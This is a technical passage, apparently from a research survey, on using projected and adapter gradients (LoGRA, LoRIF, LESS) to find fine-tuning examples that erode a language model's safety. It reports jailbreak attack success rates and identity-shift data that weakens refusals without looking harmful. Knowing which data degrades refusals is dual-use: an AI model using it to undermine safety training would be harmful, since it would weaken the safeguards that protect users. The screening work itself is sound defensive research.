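The two-sided score compares a candidate with $v = g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$, which is usually shorter than either average. If both averages have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, then $v$ has length 0.45. The projection error shrinks in proportion, to 0.005 for $d = 8192$.

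Computing the harmful and safe scores with two different random matrices would lose this advantage. Each score would have its own error of 0.011, so their difference would have an error of 0.016, more than three times the error with a shared matrix. With a shared matrix, the noise from whatever the two averages have in common cancels, and projecting $v$ itself guarantees this. Projection error still doesn't disappear relative to the signal, because the scores also shrink with the length of $v$.

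Normalising the harmful and safe scores separately causes a different problem, because components they share can stop cancelling. Take $g_{\text{harm}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0.6,\ -0.45)$, where the first entry is shared. Their difference is $(0,\ 1.25)$, so the shared entry cancels. Scaling $g_{\text{safe}}$ to length 1 turns it into $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, and the difference becomes $(-0.2,\ 1.4)$. A candidate whose gradient is non-zero only in the shared entry now gets a non-zero score. A longer projection cannot remove this error, because it arises before projection.

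### Projecting each layer from both sides

The random matrix can be very large. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model to about 4,000 numbers requires a matrix of 128 TB. The GPU code for TRAK, an earlier attribution method, reduces the memory needed for this matrix but still has to form each full gradient first. Projecting a gradient can also take more computation than producing it. A plain projection to 8,192 numbers takes about 16,000 operations per weight, while computing the gradient of a 500-token example takes 3,000.

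Choe and colleagues avoid both costs with LoGRA, which makes use of the outer products in a layer's gradient, $G = \sum_t b_t a_t^\top$. It shortens the activations $a_t$ and the output gradients $b_t$ separately, with small random matrices $R_a$ and $R_b$, and only then multiplies them:

$$\sum_t (R_b b_t)(R_a a_t)^\top = R_b\, G\, R_a^\top.$$

The result is a small matrix, and the program never forms $G$. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a 32 by 32 result, the two random matrices have 262,144 entries in total. A plain projection to the same 1,024 numbers would need 17 billion entries. For the 8-billion-weight model, LoGRA reduces the size of the projection matrices from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

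The implementation adds a side branch to each layer that applies $R_a$, then a small matrix of zeros, then the transpose of $R_b$. Because of the zeros, the branch does not change the model's output. The gradient with respect to the zero matrix is exactly the projected gradient, so ordinary backpropagation software can compute it.

Choe and colleagues stored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gradients for a billion tokens of web text in 3.5 TB. Their system then compared 79,004 pairs of training and query examples per second, against 12.2 for EK-FAC, an influence method that recomputes every training gradient for each batch of queries. Most of this 6,500-fold speed-up comes from reusing stored gradients, which would not help a one-off screen.

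### Why a 32 by 32 projection can be noisier than 1,024 plain numbers

LoGRA's savings make its inner-product estimates less accurate. Suppose two gradients are single outer products of unit vectors, $b\,a^\top$ and $b'a'^\top$. Their inner product is $(b^\top b')(a^\top a')$. LoGRA estimates each factor from only 32 numbers, with an error of about $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$, and multiplies the estimates.

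If both true factors are zero, the product of two errors of 0.18 has a typical size of 0.031, the same as for a plain projection to 1,024 numbers. If the activations are instead identical, so that $a^\top a' = 1$, while $b^\top b'$ stays zero, the true inner product is still zero. But LoGRA now multiplies the error in $b^\top b'$ by about 1 instead of by another small error, which gives an error of 0.18, nearly six times that of the plain projection. At an activation similarity of 0.5, the error is about 0.095, three times that of the plain projection.

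This case is realistic because activations from different texts often share a large common component. Real gradients sum over many tokens, and a model has many layers with independent random matrices, so the errors partly average out. But averaging over layers helps plain projections equally, so the disadvantage remains.

Hu, Hu and colleagues prove a related result for scores that include an inverse Hessian. To guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$, a plain projection needs a length proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the total size of a two-sided projection grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many numbers with a plain projection and 16 times as many with a two-sided one. They attribute the faster growth to the fact that each side must reach the required accuracy by itself.

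### LoRIF: storing rank-one factors

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses LoGRA's small matrices once more. It approximates each projected gradient $M$ by a single outer product, $M \approx p\,q^\top$, which it finds with a few rounds of power iteration (repeated multiplication by the matrix, which isolates its strongest direction). In the version that Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use for safety screening, a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 numbers becomes two vectors with 64 numbers in total. The inner product of two stored gradients no longer requires the matrices:

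$$\langle p\,q^\top,\ p'q'^\top\rangle = (p^\top p')(q^\top q').$$

This is called a bilinear score because it is linear in each of the vectors. A program can still average the references. The average of many outer products is generally not a single outer product, but the program can store it as a 32 by 32 matrix $\bar{M}$ and compute $p^\top \bar{M} q$ for each candidate.

Rank-one storage discards much of the gradient. Li and colleagues found that it kept 39% of the projected gradients' squared length in OLMo-3-7B's attention layers and 31% in its MLP layers, with similar values for GPT-2-small. For Apertus-70B, it kept 74% and 55%. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size alone, since the models also differ in architecture, data and projection size.

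The loss differs in kind from projection noise, because it always removes an example's weaker directions. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The exact inner product is 0.8. The best rank-one approximation of $M$ keeps only the entry 1, so the stored score is 0. If the part of a gradient that affects refusals is weaker than the part that teaches the task, LoRIF could miss it. Keeping more outer products per layer reduces this risk but increases storage proportionally.

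### Storage, speed and quality from 124 million to 70 billion weights

LoRIF's smaller files also speed up queries. In a test with GPT-2-small, 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA needed 211 seconds. Rank-one storage cut this to 11 seconds, and handling the inverse Hessian with less computation cut it to 7.

The timed methods differ in quality, which Li and colleagues measured with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained GPT-2-small on 100 random halves of the data and took the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of each half on the model's outputs. At the projection size used in the timing test, LoGRA had an LDS of 0.312, while rank-one storage without the less resource-intensive Hessian had only 0.187.

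LoRIF recovers quality by using part of the saved storage for larger projections. For the two larger models, which would take too long to retrain repeatedly, Li and colleagues used a tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises after one more training step on the top-ranked examples.

| Model and method | Gradient storage | Query time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
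| GPT-2-small, LoGRA, small index | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 s | LDS 0.137 |
| GPT-2-small, LoRIF, small index | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | LDS 0.139 |
| GPT-2-small, LoGRA, large index | 575 GiB | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| GPT-2-small, LoRIF, large index | 511 GiB | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | Tail-patch 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 s | Tail-patch 0.495% |
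| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, larger projection | 647 GiB | 470 s | Tail-patch 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | Tail-patch 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 334 GiB | 223 s | Tail-patch 0.262% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, larger projection | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | Tail-patch 0.391% |

At equal quality on GPT-2-small, the speed-up is closer to 6-fold than 30-fold. At the highest quality, LoRIF is slower than LoGRA because it stores 32 outer products per layer instead of one. On OLMo-3-7B, the same projection needs a twentieth of the storage and loses about a tenth of the tail-patch score.

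None of this makes the gradient pass faster. Building the OLMo-3-7B index took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU with LoGRA and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF.

A more direct test compared the scores with the measured effects of removing individual examples. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on 1,024 sequences, removed each of 50 randomly chosen examples in turn, and repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. LoRIF used 32 factors in this test, so the result provides little evidence about rank-one storage. The low correlations also show that predictions for individual examples remain imprecise, even on a small task.

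Li and colleagues searched OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data for examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries, but that a search by similar hidden states missed. One was a jailbreak prompt that asked for a discriminatory monologue set in an imagined future. The training answer raised safety concerns, added a disclaimer and then provided the monologue. This example ranked first for queries on other sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and a consumer-protection case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to comply after a disclaimer. They chose the case by hand and did not retrain the model without the example.

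### Does the inverse Hessian matter for a ranking?

LoGRA and LoRIF estimate influence functions, so their scores include an inverse Hessian, also called the curvature term. They approximate the Hessian by summing the outer product of each projected training gradient with itself, then adding a damping term $\lambda$ to the diagonal. For one layer of GPT-2-small at LoRIF's largest projection size, this matrix would take more than 80 GB.

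LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are strongest. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the total squared size of the training gradients along direction $i$, and let $x_i$ and $x'_i$ be the components of the two compared gradients $g$ and $g'$ along it. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\langle g, g'\rangle - \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\, x_i x'_i\Big).$$

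This is the plain inner product minus most of the contribution from directions common to the training data. Two gradients that agree only in a direction shared by thousands of examples therefore get a low score.

Reddy and colleagues drop the subtracted sum in their version, SimpleLoRIF. They argue that screening needs only the order of the examples, not calibrated estimates of influence. But the curvature term can change that order because it changes different directions by different amounts, rather than multiplying every score by the same positive number, which would preserve the order.

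Take the reference direction $v = (1, 1)$ and a Hessian that is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them. Applying its inverse turns $v$ into $(0.1,\ 1)$. Two candidates of length 1 then score as follows:

| Candidate | Plain inner product | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| B = (0.28, 0.96) | 1.24 | 0.99 |

A ranks first when curvature is ignored and second when it is included, because most of A's agreement with the reference lies along the first axis, where the rest of the data gives the loss high curvature.

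In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the curvature term lowered LoGRA's LDS on GPT-2-small sharply, from 0.312 to 0.058. The tail-patch score on OLMo-3-7B fell proportionally much less, from 0.546% to 0.411%. Removing the term from a stored index saved almost no query time in either case, because reading the gradients took just as long.

These results may overstate how much a safety score would lose. The version without curvature used raw inner products, whereas safety scores usually normalise the gradients. The subtraction in a two-sided score may also remove some of the same common directions. LDS also measures the effects of a whole training run, while the first-order safety score estimates the effect of a single step.

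SimpleLoRIF also filters usefully without curvature. When Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring fifth of a large fine-tuning dataset, the ASR of Qwen 3 1.7B under an optimised jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, while removing a random fifth did not lower it. The simpler ranking therefore contains information about safety. Reddy and colleagues did not run the same filter with curvature, so their result does not show whether curvature would improve it.

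The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers inner products but not inverses, so it does not guarantee that projection preserves scores that account for curvature. Hu, Hu and colleagues show that without damping, projection preserves these scores only if the projected gradients have at least as many entries as there are independent directions in the training gradients. For large models, that number is typically close to the number of examples, so a million candidates would need about a million entries each. Damping reduces the necessary length, which then depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds $\lambda$. In tests on small image classifiers, a length of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough.

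More damping makes the projected score match the unprojected one more closely, but it also brings both closer to a plain inner product. In those tests, LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value of $\lambda$. Hu, Hu and colleagues also identify an error that affects gradients from outside the training data. Part of such a gradient may lie in directions absent from every training gradient. That part has no effect on the exact score, but projection mixes it with the other directions and adds noise. Safety references usually come from outside the training data, since developers write harmful answers for the comparison and don't train on them.

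### How long should a projected gradient be?

Three groups varied the projection size and reached different results. Xia and colleagues projected the gradients of LoRA adapters to four sizes, used each size to select 5% of a pool of instruction data, and trained a model on each selection. The average score on three capability benchmarks rose with projection size, from 48.4 at 1,024 numbers per gradient to 48.8, 49.2 and then 49.7 at 8,192. Random selection scored 46.0, so the shortest projection provided about two thirds of the longest projection's gain over random selection.

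The increase is somewhat uncertain because Xia and colleagues tested each length with only one random seed. In their main results, scores on individual benchmarks varied between seeds by about as much as they changed here from one length to the next. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score did not rise steadily with length. Most of the gain came from the other two benchmarks, which test multilingual question answering and difficult reasoning.

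Reddy and colleagues found that projection size had little effect on either quality or speed. They scored each question in a mathematics benchmark by its gradient's similarity to that of the nearest training example, and measured quality as the AUC for predicting which questions the model newly solved after training. Their chosen configuration reached only 0.684, where 0.5 is chance, so the prediction was weak even at its best and small improvements would be hard to detect. They did not select data or compare trained models in this test.

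The two projections also differ in size. Xia and colleagues compress all adapter gradients into one vector of at most 8,192 numbers. Reddy and colleagues project each layer separately and use the last four transformer blocks. With seven large weight matrices per block, as in Qwen 3, this gives 28,672 numbers before the rank-one step. Their projections may already have been so long that lengthening them further would make no difference.

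Li and colleagues saw the strongest effect of projection size. Each time they quadrupled LoGRA's projection size on GPT-2-small, LDS rose, first from 0.137 to 0.214 and then to 0.312. LDS sums the predicted effects of half the training data, so it depends on the whole ranking as well as its top. The scores also included a curvature estimate, which improves with projection size too.

None of these tests ranked examples by their effect on refusals, so a projection length that suits capability data may not suit a safety screen. A developer can measure the projection noise by rescoring a sample of the candidates with a new random matrix. If the two lists of highest-scoring examples differ substantially, the projection is too short for the screen.

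## What changes when only adapter gradients are used?

A scoring program can also shorten gradients by attaching a LoRA adapter, a pair of small trainable matrices, to some of the model's weight matrices and computing gradients only for the adapter. In a typical setup, this makes each gradient about 50 times shorter and saves about a third of the arithmetic. The score loses no accuracy to first order if the developer then fine-tunes the same adapter. If the developer fine-tunes all the weights instead, the score is only approximate, and there is little evidence on how accurate the approximation is.

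### From the full gradient to the adapter gradient

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two small matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA.$$

For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ is much smaller than both $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

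Let $G$ be the full gradient, the one for $W$. A small change $\delta B$ changes $W$ by $s\,\delta B\,A$, so the loss changes by

$$\langle G,\ s\,\delta B\,A\rangle = \langle s\,G A^\top,\ \delta B\rangle.$$

The gradient for $B$ is therefore $s\,GA^\top$, and the same steps for $A$ give $s\,B^\top G$.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the adapter does not change the model's output at first. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, point out that the gradient for $A$ is then zero, and the gradient for $B$ is the full gradient multiplied by a random matrix. A new adapter thus performs a random projection, but only on the input side of $G$. The inner product of two such gradients is

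$$s^2\langle GA^\top,\ G'A^\top\rangle = s^2\langle G A^\top A,\ G'\rangle.$$

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the expected value of $A^\top A$ is $r/(3d_{\text{in}})$ times the identity matrix under the usual random initialization. Within each layer, the adapter score is therefore proportional to the full score on average, with noise that depends on the particular $A$.

LoGRA instead shortens both sides of $G$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer at rank 32, a new adapter gives 131,072 numbers per example and LoGRA gives 1,024. The adapter's longer vector is more accurate because it keeps the output side exact. For example, if two one-token gradients have perpendicular output gradients, the adapter's inner product is exactly zero, however similar their activations are.

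Once training has moved $B$ away from zero, the projection is no longer purely random. Suppose a 2 by 2 layer has a rank-one adapter with $A = (1\ \ 0)$ and $B = (1\ \ 0)^\top$. The gradient for $B$ contains $g_{11}$ and $g_{21}$, and the gradient for $A$ contains $g_{11}$ and $g_{12}$. Neither contains the entry $g_{22}$ of the layer's full gradient, so two examples whose full gradients agree only in that entry get a score of zero. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with rank 128, the adapter's gradient covers about 6% of the layer's independent directions.

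Training also determines these directions. Under plain gradient descent, early in training, $B$ is a sum of past gradients multiplied by $A^\top$, so $B^\top G$ captures a candidate's gradient only along output directions in which earlier data changed the layer. If those data hardly affected refusals, this half of the adapter gradient may contain little information about safety.

*Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) shows that the missing part of the gradient has no first-order effect on any step the adapter can take, so it makes no difference to a developer who fine-tunes the same adapter. A new adapter with a different random $A$ would take different steps, so a developer who plans to use LoRA should start fine-tuning from the scoring adapter's random initialization.

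### What adapters save

Xia and colleagues attached adapters of rank 128 to all the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B. This gave 135 million trainable weights, 1.95% of the total. For 270,000 examples scored at four checkpoints, a total of 1.08 million gradients, the storage at 2 bytes per number would be:

| Stored vector | Numbers per gradient | One gradient | All gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7 billion | 14 GB | 15 PB |
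| Adapter weights | 135 million | 270 MB | 292 TB |
| Adapter weights, then random projection | 8,192 | 16 KB | 17.7 GB |

Using only adapter gradients makes the projection practical, but doesn't by itself make a stored index practical. For a model with $P$ weights, projecting to 8,192 numbers takes about $320P$ operations instead of $16{,}000P$. This is well below the $2{,}000P$ needed to compute the adapter gradient of a 500-token example.

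Adapter gradients also make it easier to process examples in batches. Separate gradients for 16 examples take up 4.3 GB instead of 224 GB, so they fit on one GPU.

Using adapter gradients reduces the gradient computation only from $6P$ to about $4P$ operations per token, because it removes just the weight-gradient step for the frozen matrices. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, and the backward pass still carries input gradients through the frozen layers to the lowest adapter. A developer therefore still needs hardware that can run the target model forwards and backwards on every candidate example.

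### LESS, the pipeline that later work adapts

LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, combines adapter gradients with random projection. It selects from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples drawn from four public datasets. In a warm-up stage, it trains the adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. It then computes every example's adapter gradient at all four checkpoints, adjusts each gradient for the Adam optimiser, projects it to 8,192 numbers and stores the result in a reusable index.

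To select data for a skill, the program averages the gradients of the reference examples for each subtask. It computes each candidate's cosine similarity to each average and sums the similarities over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. Each candidate's score is its highest sum for any subtask, and the program keeps the top 5% of the pool.

The adjustment is needed because Adam does not move the weights along the plain gradient. For a candidate's gradient $g$ at training step $t$, the optimiser computes, entry by entry,

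$$m' = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad v' = \frac{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are running averages of past gradients and their squares, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly those averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. LESS compares the candidate's update $\Gamma$ with the plain gradient of the references, because the update determines how the weights change and the reference gradient determines how that change affects the loss. Warm-up training supplies $m$ and $v$, which do not exist before training.

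Dividing by recent gradient size can reverse the ranking of two candidates. For example, suppose the reference gradient is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and recent gradients had typical sizes of 0.1 in the first entry and 1 in the second. If we ignore the running average of gradients, a candidate with the gradient $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ produces the update $(6,\ 0.8)$, and its cosine similarity to the reference falls from 1 to 0.70. A candidate with the gradient $(0.1,\ 1)$ produces the update $(1,\ 1)$, and its similarity rises from 0.86 to 0.99.

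In practice the adjustment made a modest difference. Xia and colleagues selected data with each version of the score and trained Llama-2-7B on the selections. The average over three benchmarks was 50.5 with the Adam version, 49.7 with plain gradients, 47.8 with only the signs of the gradients, and 46.0 with random data. Plain gradients did slightly better than Adam on one benchmark. Ding and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between example values under Adam and under plain gradient descent, which would suggest much larger gaps than these.

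Xia and colleagues measured the cost of each stage on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory:

| Stage | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up training | 6 hours | not reported |
| Gradients at four checkpoints | 48 hours | 17.7 GB |
| Selecting data for one skill | under 1 minute | not reported |

Storing 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each for 270,000 examples at 4 checkpoints takes 17.7 GB, which matches the storage figure. The 48 hours correspond to about six gradients per second.

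### How LESS fared in later tests

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested whether similarity under LESS predicts the effect of training. They sorted candidates into ten groups, from most to least similar to a target task's reference examples, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, the loss on the reference examples rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. Sorting by hidden states or by a separate text-embedding model gave weak or inconsistent trends. Adapter gradients therefore predict changes in loss, as expected from the first-order derivation.

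Task performance followed the ranking less closely. LESS similarity correlated strongly with performance on four of five tasks. But when models were trained on the most similar group of data, choosing that group by text embeddings gave better performance than choosing it by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a higher loss. The relationship was also less consistent for newer models and for a different candidate pool. A safety screen could have the same problem, because ASR measures a model's behavior, while the score estimates changes in loss.

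In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to select data for improving several of Llama-3-8B's skills at once. The model averaged 43.9 over seven benchmarks when LESS selected 5% of the pool, 44.4 at 10% and 45.2 at 15%. With random selection it averaged 43.4, 44.9 and 45.7, so LESS did better only at 5%.

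Dai and colleagues trace the problem to LESS using each candidate's highest score across tasks, which favours tasks whose scores are higher across the whole pool. They standardised the scores for each reference example and repeatedly added the candidate that most improved the least-covered task. This raised the averages to 44.6, 46.0 and 46.1 with the same gradients. A safety screen that takes the highest similarity over several categories of harm could likewise flag mostly examples close to one category, so it should put the categories on a common scale first.

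### Do adapter scores predict damage under full fine-tuning?

The original LESS experiments don't show what changes when only adapter gradients are used, because Xia and colleagues trained all their final models with LoRA. The algebra gives some reason for optimism, since with a new adapter on every layer, the score is a noisy version of the full-gradient score, but LESS differs from that case in several ways.

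It places adapters only on the attention matrices, which hold about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights. Full fine-tuning also changes the feed-forward layers, which can dominate the gradient. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much gradient a new adapter would receive at each of 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. A single feed-forward matrix in layer 6 accounted for 15% to 18% of the total squared length. Their measure divides by input width, which is three times larger for this matrix than for the attention matrices. Without that division, the matrix accounts for roughly a third of the full gradient's squared length, which an attention-only score omits.

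The Adam adjustment adds another mismatch, because rescaling the entries of $GA^\top$ is not the same as rescaling the entries of $G$ and then multiplying by $A^\top$. LESS therefore models Adam's updates to an adapter, which can differ from its updates to the full weights.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared adapter and full gradients on a safety task. They mixed 250 openly harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture, once with LoRA and once updating all weights. For each harmful test request, they ranked the training examples and measured precision at 100, the share of the top 100 that were harmful. Random ranking would give 0.05.

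| Method | LoRA: precision | LoRA: time | All weights: precision | All weights: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.851 | 0.56 hours | 0.283 | 140 hours |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.683 | 0.52 hours | out of memory | out of memory |
| DataInf | 0.035 | 10.28 hours | out of memory | out of memory |

LESS was 250 times faster with adapter gradients and found three times as many harmful examples, but this does not show that adapter gradients are better for screening. The two runs produced different fine-tuned models, so the gradients were not the only difference. The scores also came from models that had already trained on the harmful data, whereas a screen runs before training. Finally, the precision of LESS with LoRA is uncertain, because the study's main results give a different figure, 0.425, for what appears to be the same task, and Li, Zhao and colleagues do not explain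 the difference. With that figure, the advantage over full gradients shrinks by three quarters.

Precision with all weights may have been low because the fully fine-tuned model had learned its training examples too well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a token's gradient under the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of the token, even if that token is the one that matters.

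One experiment used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B made-up facts, then used adapter gradients to search for the training documents that had taught each fact. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, plain inner products placed only 1% of the correct documents among the top 50. Removing the $1-p$ factor raised this to 35%, and also counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. The adapter gradients therefore contained the information needed to find the documents, which is less surprising for a model that learned the facts through the same adapter than it would be for one trained in full.

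DataInf, which estimates influence functions for models trained with LoRA, also did poorly at finding harmful data in Li, Zhao and colleagues' main results. Its precision at 100 was between 0.003 and 0.133 on three models, while LESS reached 0.425 to 0.556. On training data with factual errors, DataInf usually did better than LESS. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of most gradient methods on harmful data to differences in gradient length. Normalising TracIn's gradients layer by layer raised its precision on Llama-2-7B from 0.113 to 0.281. DataInf's poor results on harmful data are therefore weak evidence against using adapter gradients in general.

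A cleaner test would compute adapter and full scores from the same safety-tuned model before any further fine-tuning, then fine-tune all its weights on the top examples from each ranking and compare the ASR. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead measured how well the scores detect openly harmful examples, so their results don't show how well adapter scores find harmless-looking data that damages a fully fine-tuned model. The same uncertainty applies to work that treats adapter scores as correct. *Influcoder* (2026), for example, trains a small text encoder to reproduce rankings from LoRA gradients and uses those rankings as ground truth.

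A developer who plans to fine-tune all the weights can avoid the problem by projecting the weight gradients directly. Reddy and colleagues do this with LoGRA's projection, which includes the feed-forward layers and needs no adapter or warm-up training. LoGRA never forms the full weight gradients, so it needs about as much computation as adapters on the same layers. Adapters have a clear advantage only when the developer will fine-tune with LoRA, because the score then measures the steps that training will take.

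## How many checkpoints, layers and tokens does the score need?

Projection and adapters shorten each gradient, but scoring still requires a forward and backward pass through the model for every candidate. Using fewer checkpoints, layers or tokens reduces this computation. Safety screens have worked well with a single checkpoint, the model before fine-tuning. Scoring only the last few transformer blocks roughly halves the computation, although the only direct test of how many blocks to keep used mathematics questions. Scoring only the start of each answer can also work, but it misses anything harmful that comes later.

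### What each checkpoint adds

With $k$ checkpoints, the safety score becomes a weighted sum:

$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bar\eta_i\,\langle \hat g_i(z),\ v_i\rangle.$$

Here $\hat g_i(z)$ is the candidate's normalised gradient at checkpoint $i$, $v_i$ is the reference direction at the same checkpoint, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during epoch $i$. Xia and colleagues average the rate over each epoch because it falls during training. If they used the rate at each step instead, an example could score higher merely because shuffling placed it early.

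Scoring at each checkpoint takes a separate pass over the data, which lasts about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning. For a four-epoch job, scoring at one checkpoint therefore adds 25% to the running time, and scoring at four doubles it.

LESS weights each checkpoint by the average learning rate in its epoch, and that rate falls along a cosine curve over four epochs. Ignoring the brief rise at the start, the averages are about 95%, 69%, 31% and 5% of the peak. The last checkpoint therefore takes a quarter of the computation but has only 2.5% of the total weight, so dropping it should hardly change the ranking.

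Gradients change during training because they depend on what the model still gets wrong. Suppose many answers in a dataset begin with "1." and the model gives that token a probability of 0.1. The token then contributes a large gradient in every such example. Once training raises the probability to 0.95, that contribution nearly vanishes, and the parts specific to each example make up more of the gradient. Gradients may therefore mostly reflect a dataset's format early in training and its content later.

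A developer cannot take checkpoints from the real training run, because that run depends on which examples the screen removes. Warm-up training on a random sample avoids this circularity. Xia and colleagues tested how much it helps by selecting data for Llama-2-7B with different scoring weights:

| Weights used for scoring | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Four checkpoints, warm-up on all data | 50.5 |
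| Four checkpoints, warm-up on 25% | 49.9 |
| Four checkpoints, warm-up on 5% | 49.3 |
| One checkpoint from warm-up | 47.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, no warm-up | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no warm-up | 46.2 |
| None (random selection) | 46.0 |

Using one checkpoint gave just over half the gain of using four, and models without warm-up gave almost no gain. Xia and colleagues infer that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning and little afterwards, though they did not compare the gradients directly.

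The table probably overstates the value of warm-up itself. The models without warm-up had only one set of weights, so the fair comparison is with the single warm-up checkpoint, which is 1.6 points better. Those models also had no optimiser state, so Xia and colleagues scored with plain gradients instead of Adam updates. In a separate test, that change alone lowered the average by 0.8 points. The remaining 0.8 points are about as large as the variation between random seeds on a single benchmark.

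### Why safety may need only the starting weights

He and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both score with the original aligned model and do no warm-up. Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, their leave-one-out theorem:

$$\text{FIHS}^*(z) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\big[\langle u(\nabla\ell(z;\theta)),\ \nabla S(x;\theta)\rangle\big] + O(n\eta^2).$$

$\text{FIHS}^*(z)$ is the expected drop in safety from including $z$ in training, and the average is over harmful requests $x$ and the weights $\theta$ reached during $n$ training steps. As before, $S$ is the gap between the logits of "I" and "Sure", and $u$ turns a gradient into an update. The theorem assumes that $S$ is differentiable, that updates are bounded in size, and that the learning rate is small and constant.

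The proof compares two runs that see the same data in the same order, except that one also trains on $z$ at a random point:

1. Before that point the runs are identical.
2. The step on $z$ moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta$, and a Taylor expansion of its effect on $S$ gives the inner product in the theorem.
3. From then on, both runs take the same steps from slightly different weights. The weights differ by an amount of order $\eta$, so the effect of each later step differs by order $\eta^2$.
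4. At most $n$ steps follow, which gives a total error of order $n\eta^2$.

The theorem averages over the whole training path, so it does not directly justify scoring at the initial weights, but its assumptions nearly do. Bounded updates move the weights by at most order $n\eta$, which changes a smooth inner product by at most the same order. After multiplication by $\eta$, using the initial weights adds an error of order $n\eta^2$, the same order as the error already in the theorem.

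It is less clear whether this error is small in practice. The main term is of order $\eta$, so the relative error is of order $n\eta$. A typical run by Hu and colleagues has about 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so $n\eta$ is about 0.04. But this figure leaves out constants that depend on the length of the updates, and Adam's updates get longer with more trainable weights. The proof also assumes that each update depends only on the current gradient, whereas Adam's running averages carry a gradient's effect into later steps.

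The experimental evidence for initial weights is stronger. Hu and colleagues added 100 openly harmful examples to 1,000 dialogue summaries and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture. Filtering lowered the ASR from 98% to 1%. With 100 identity-shift examples, which erode safety without being openly harmful, it lowered the ASR from 75% to 1%. In both cases the dangerous examples came from a different source than the rest, so they were probably easier to separate than harmless-looking examples within one ordinary dataset.

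Hu and colleagues also scored a fixed mixture with a series of checkpoints from benign fine-tuning. Models trained on the filtered data stayed safe whichever checkpoint was used for scoring. Benign warm-up therefore did not make the filtering worse, but the starting model already filtered so well that warm-up could hardly have improved on it.

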